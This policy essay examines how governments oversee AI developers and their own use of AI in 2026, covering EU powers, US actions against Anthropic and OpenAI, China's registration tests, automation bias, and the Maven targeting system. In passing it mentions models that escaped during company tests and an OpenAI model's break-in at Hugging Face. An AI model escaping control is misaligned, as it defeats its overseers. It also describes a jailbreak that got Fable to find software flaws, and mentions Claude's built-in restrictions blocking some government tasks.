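Safety practices are harder to judge, so the Commission would have to use stronger powers. It could test a model, repeat some of the developer's own tests, and publish whether the results agreed. If it found a serious gap, it would need to order a specific change and check that the developer had made it. If a safeguard then appeared in the company's products in Europe but not elsewhere, that would be about as clear a case of constraint as the age check in Italy.

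If the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic open, they will also show whether the Act covers a model that causes harm before its release. A ruling that it does would let the Commission influence how companies run their most dangerous tests. If the research exemption applies, the Commission could have strong powers over models on sale but very little power over the tests in which both companies' models escaped.

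## Government power to block a model in the United States and China

By December 2026 the European Commission had the power to make a developer withdraw a model but had never used it. The US had no law written for that purpose, but in June 2026 the government made Anthropic take two models offline within hours. In China, companies need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. Such powers can clearly constrain developers, but it is harder to say who constrains the officials using them.

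### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

- create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models";
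- design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. It creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer can't use it to sue if officials keep asking for more time.

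An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One concern was that voluntary review could become licensing. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the White House denied overseeing models at all, saying on social media, "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects".

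An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports.

### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for every customer.

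Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, and that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

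This account comes from a company that wanted its product back, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also called the decision arbitrary, because it was made without formal tests or an agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. Transformer reported that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the decision.

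The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls these rules a "strained fit" for AI models. A model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

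Anthropic would have had difficulty testing this argument in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

Anthropic negotiated instead. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Fortune (2026). The company had recently filed confidentially to go public, so a long legal fight over its best products would have come at a bad time. On 27 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

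The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments in return. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that Fable would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users got a weaker product for those tasks. Lutnick explained only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer couldn't tell from that explanation what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

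### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each partner, and that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release but not that the limits would be this severe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limited preview replaced a planned open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

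OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, and that a programme isn't really voluntary when the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The threat of punishment probably influenced OpenAI, but the company had been showing the model to officials for a month and might have accepted some limits anyway.

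### A framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it.

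In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records it found, which total 60 pages and were all withheld in full. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

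The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, material that another law protects, and privileged communications such as internal deliberations. The third is the hardest to justify because it generally protects advice officials receive before a decision, not a final policy that an agency applies. If the seven-page framework contains the rules now in use, a court may reject the third exemption, though the government could still win on the other two.

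Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to pass the government's hacking tests if they were published, and criminals could learn which techniques work. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the time limits and the names of the officials who decide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute temporarily lost access to new models that autumn.

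The administration has been more open about a separate agreement with AI companies. In September it announced a new executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence", and the vice president said he preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord isn't binding. In December the companies accepted its first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January. These steps could improve the companies' safety work, but they don't limit what the government may do to a company.

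### The bills before Congress

Only Congress can create a clear legal basis for the power to block models, and it has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main frontier AI proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

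| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to stop a model | Standards and other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | A licensing system for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary could block a release | Government safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |

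All three would turn an improvised power into a legal one. How far they would also restrain the government depends on the procedure it must follow to use that power. The events of June suggest four useful safeguards.

- Published criteria would have told Anthropic before the launch whether a narrow jailbreak was a reason to withdraw a model.
- A deadline would have forced a decision. If an emergency order lapsed after 14 days, officials would have had to renew it on 26 June, with reasons, or let the models return.
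- An appeal would have let a judge examine the evidence, in private if necessary, and ask why other models with the same ability were still on sale.
- A report to Congress would have described the commitments that Anthropic made to get its models back.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards published criteria, because models would have to meet government standards. The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so officials would rely more on their own judgement of what is dangerous when deciding whether to block a model. Deadlines matter most under the MONITOR Act, because an agency can stop a model that needs approval by doing nothing. An agency that can only order a halt has to act, and can more easily be made to explain its decision.

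Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. Unless the standards arrived early, the government could spend more than a year with a new power to stop models and few of the rules for using it. Congress could fix this by making each emergency order expire quickly and allowing an immediate appeal.

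The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the decision. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

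### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public in mainland China a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. This category covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews applications with its provincial offices and publishes lists of registered services. Officials call this registration, but it works much like a licence.

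China also publishes much of its standard. Under a technical document from 2024, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, a limit meant to stop developers from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

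These rules give developers a strong reason to filter training data and adjust a model's answers before launch, especially on politics. They do much less about dangerous capabilities, since nearly all the listed risks concern the content of a model's output. The Interim Measures also exempt development and internal use, so they would not cover a model that escaped during a company's own tests, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

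Since September 2025, China has required AI services to label the content they generate, with hidden labels in the file and, in many cases, visible ones. Platforms have had to check for these labels. Penalties for violations in 2026 gave companies and users a reason to add labels or remove unlabelled material. Labelling can help people recognise a fake video, but it doesn't restrict which models a developer may build or what those models can do.

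Chinese developers know more than American ones about the test they have to pass, but they have less protection from the officials who apply it. Vague terms such as harm to social stability give those officials wide discretion. A company can legally ask for a review or sue, but Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. China's system also shows why American critics worry about political demands. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. In China, political control of speech was part of the system's purpose from the start.

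### Constraint without accountability

The American cases show that oversight can constrain developers. Anthropic withdrew two models it was already selling, while objecting publicly. OpenAI had planned an open launch but restricted it, citing the government's request. Both cases provide good evidence of what the company would otherwise have done, which is missing from most of the record on safety frameworks.

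Few critics make such a broad claim, however. Green's criticism is about people who review a program's decisions, and Frimpong's is about safety staff inside companies. A government's power to shut down a product by sending a letter doesn't make either group more effective.

It is also unclear from these cases whether the public became safer. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, taking Fable offline did little to hinder attackers and deprived people who used it to fix software of a good tool. Control over releases did not prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test at OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act would cover this gap by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

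A second claim is that power without published standards or independent review is only control, not accountability, and may be arbitrary or favour some firms. The distinction follows from Bovens's definition of accountability. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic act, but neither Anthropic nor the public could make the department explain itself. Anthropic did not object to a blocking power itself, but asked that it have a basis in statute and a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

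Favouritism is harder to prove. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which gave it a possible motive beyond security. But it restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which makes a grudge alone a less likely explanation. It treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch instead of issuing an order afterwards, but that may be because officials had learned from the disruption in June.

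Officials can also play favourites when they choose which trusted partners get early access to a model. If a bank or software company gets a strong model weeks before its competitors, it can find and fix flaws in its own systems first. The Center for American Progress warns that secrecy could let a government give early access to one political party before an election and deny it to the other, but it has no evidence that this has happened.

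Two interventions are too few to reveal a pattern. Suppose the government eventually reviews ten models, three of them from one company, and delays only those three. The chance of picking those three at random would be 1 in 120. That would be good evidence that the choice was not random, but the company's models might have been the best at hacking. To rule that out, outsiders would need to see the threshold and each model's score, or at least rely on a judge or congressional committee that had seen them.

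## Whether oversight limits governments' own use of AI

Governments that use AI usually write the first safeguard themselves, and the most common one requires an official to check the program's output. Green found this rule in policies around the world and doubted that it protects anyone. Whether it does depends largely on whether officials notice the program's errors, which researchers have often tested.

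### Do reviewers catch a program's mistakes?

Automation bias is psychologists' term for undue deference to a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people follow automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and check less when automation is present. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

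Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but not reliably. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent.

Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong places. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to change the least accurate recommendations, and their changes made the final decisions worse on average. Yet the option to make changes raised the share of people who chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human from 66 to 73 percent. The safeguard made the algorithm more popular and the decisions less accurate, which is close to what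 Green feared.

In 2025 the European Commission's research centre reported an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory program as from a fair one.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. When a fault made Allegheny County's program display wrong risk scores, staff overrode many of the errors. They also had the caller's account and the family's records. Reviewers with their own evidence can catch errors that they could not detect from the score alone.

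### A legal duty that is hard to test

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) criticised the draft law for giving little guidance on what makes oversight effective. The final text still sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

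*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) says tests are likely to range from simple checklists, which are cheaper, to experiments on whether the oversight works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time. An agency could pass that check by providing an override button, even if operators never use it.

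A better test would be to plant known errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer finds. If a benefits program makes 2,000 decisions a month and gets 5 percent wrong, a reviewer who catches 30 percent of those 100 errors lets 70 through. The agency would at least know the figure and could decide whether to retrain the reviewer, allow more time per case or stop using the program.

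Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding it should not harm their careers, as it might where managers judge staff by how many cases they close.

### Two welfare scandals

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and repay it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined the riskiest. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials examining applications did not know why the scores were high. If staff found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes.

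Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic, not AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme would average this to A$1,000 every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income. The government had largely removed the staff who used to check such mismatches, and it left people to disprove the debts. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

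Both governments had plenty of overseers, and several of them knew about the problem years before the practice stopped.

| Overseer | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers | An adviser called the treatment of some parents unlawful in 2017; managers ignored the memo | Warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law; the scheme went ahead |
| Ombudsman | Called for compensation in 2017 | Criticised the scheme's fairness in 2017 but did not settle whether it was legal |
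| Courts and tribunals | The highest administrative court upheld full repayment until October 2019 | Tribunal members rejected individual debts from 2017; a Federal Court case ended in November 2019 |
| Parliament | A few members pressed for documents; an inquiry reported in 2020 | A Senate committee recommended suspension in 2017; the government refused |

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, along with members of parliament who kept demanding documents, did most to end the deadlock in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The court reversed its position only after the journalists' reports had made the affair a national scandal. The inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

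Robodebt ended because the government expected to lose in court. Deanna Amato challenged her debt with help from a legal aid service, and in September 2019 the government's senior lawyer advised that the scheme had no proper legal basis. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and conceded Amato's case eight days later. Tribunal members had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier, but their decisions were private and bound the government only in each case. Officials did not appeal those decisions, and so avoided a public ruling that would have applied to everyone.

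Oversight eventually ended both practices, which is evidence that oversight of governments is not only for show. But the practices continued for more than two years after the ombudsmen's reports. The ombudsmen and government lawyers could find the problem but could not order the government to stop. Courts with that power either deferred to the government or had not yet heard the right case.

### The court that stopped SyRI

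A Dutch court acted much faster on another system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined data on housing, benefits, taxes and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

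The government had kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters couldn't adapt to it. The court held that without more openness nobody could check whether the system was accurate or discriminatory, and counted this against the government. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* also faced a secret program, but allowed judges to keep using it as long as it came with written warnings. Judges can restrict a program they don't understand if they require the government to show that it is acceptable.

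The groups in The Hague could also challenge the law itself, without waiting for someone to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused them. They therefore avoided the problem Australians had faced, where each challenge settled only one person's case. But the ruling did not end such data sharing for good. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law that lets public bodies and companies pool data to detect crime and fraud.

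### Registers, impact assessments and inventories

Affected people can't challenge a program they don't know about, so some governments have promised to list theirs. The measured record is poor.

| Duty | What it requires | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies describe their algorithms; largely voluntary | The Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, 5 percent of them in the register |
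| British transparency records | Central departments must publish records of important algorithms, since 2024 | The Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025 |
| Canadian impact assessments | Departments score an automated system's risks and publish the result | Fewer than 20 published by spring 2024, when researchers had found about 300 automated tools |
| US federal inventories | Agencies list their uses of AI every year | The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that 15 of 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate |

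The Canadian figures overstate the failure, because many of those tools were too old or too minor to need an assessment. Canada's rules also require more than a list of systems. A questionnaire assigns each system one of four impact levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The assessment therefore restricts how the government can use a system, but the restriction relies on human review, with all its weaknesses.

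A register entry can also repeat a reassuring claim without testing it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who can receive benefits. The entry stresses that a caseworker has the final say, but the researchers point out that caseworkers may trust Avola too much because they think it simply applies the law. Still, the entry gave the researchers a specific claim to criticise.

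It is hard to find a clear case of a government dropping an AI system because it had to list the system publicly, but governments have dropped systems after audits or tests. In 2021, Rotterdam suspended a program that ranked welfare recipients for investigation after the city's auditors criticised it. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fairer one, but abandoned it after finding in a 2023 trial on real applications that it was still biased. Amsterdam's decision is good evidence of constraint, since the city gave up a project it had wanted and paid for.

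US rules have also tried to make agencies stop using some of the AI systems they list. In 2024 the White House gave agencies until that December to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards, though agencies could get extensions and waivers. The Trump administration replaced this in 2025 with a similar rule for "high-impact" AI. An inventory could show that such a rule works only if it recorded which systems an agency retired and why.

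The rules on governments' own use of AI mostly leave out the uses that could do the most harm. The US inventories of government AI use exclude the Defense Department, Canada's rules exempt national security systems, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military AI.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

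That morning, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval facility. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least about 120 of the dead were children.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, which are known only through leaks. Just Security summarises reports that a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated information in a military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems did not communicate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays claims by three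 CNN sources that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. The targeting platform itself contained such warnings.

Accounts differ on AI's share of the blame for the strike on an Iranian school. Semafor's sources blame people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed overreliance on AI alongside old satellite images and staffing cuts. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

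Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly used within Maven. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest, while The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

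A person probably approved the strike, as the retired general David Petraeus believes. But Semafor notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. This fits the experiments, which suggest that checking the same faulty data a second time adds little protection.

The speed of the campaign may have made careful checks less likely. If each target needed half an hour of checking, a thousand targets in a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock. The Pentagon could have provided that many people, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so speed doesn't excuse the lack of checks. But when software finds targets faster, more people are needed to check them, and officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been cutting staff.

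### Whether a supplier's terms can bind the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts banned two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and the company refused to drop the bans. The day before the war, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation Congress had created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

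Anthropic challenged the designation under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, finding that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The officials had little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and the day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

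On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority wrote that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the risks. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

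On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed three pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November.

Even a complete victory in court would give Anthropic little control over military AI. The California court described the usage terms as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. It would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. The court also accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that its rivals raised no such objections.

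Limits trained into the model would be harder to evade because they work even when the company can't see what the user is doing. But the appeals court treated that kind of limit as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company, so a company with effective restrictions may find it harder to remain a supplier.

The terms would not have prevented the Minab strike, because they banned lethal autonomous warfare and officials describe a process in which people made the final decision. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had never objected to particular military operations.

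### When the user is secret and sovereign

The Pentagon's own rule requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it. Outsiders have done the most to reveal the facts about Minab.

| Overseer | What it contributed | Why it could not do more |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Reported the old intelligence, the missed note and the ignored warnings | They depend on officials willing to talk |
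| Congress | Members demanded the findings in July | The Pentagon had not released them by late November |
| UN mission | Counted the dead and assessed the strike's legality | It cannot compel the United States to act |
| Courts | Ruled on Anthropic's exclusion | The lawsuits did not concern the strike |
| Anthropic | Banned two uses | It could not see how the military used Claude |

Chance plays a large part in what the public learns about governments' use of AI. According to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, the public learned that the military had used another model, Grok, in strikes on Iran because the Trump administration mentioned it in a court filing defending Elon Musk's data centre.

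Courts are unlikely to limit governments' use of AI during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Iranian families suing over military targeting would face even greater obstacles, because American courts rarely hear such claims.

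Congress has the strongest remaining oversight powers. Its committees can read classified records, summon officials and attach conditions to military spending. Members of both armed services committees could ask how many of Maven's recommendations officers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how often they bypassed a warning about old intelligence. These figures would reveal no targets. If officers rejected almost none of the recommendations, or bypassed the warnings hundreds of times, the problem would extend well beyond one school.

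Congress could also require software that blocks a target from going to approval until an analyst has compared recent images with the old ones. This control wouldn't depend on a tired reviewer. Any emergency exception for commanders would need a named officer's signature, so investigators would know whom to question.
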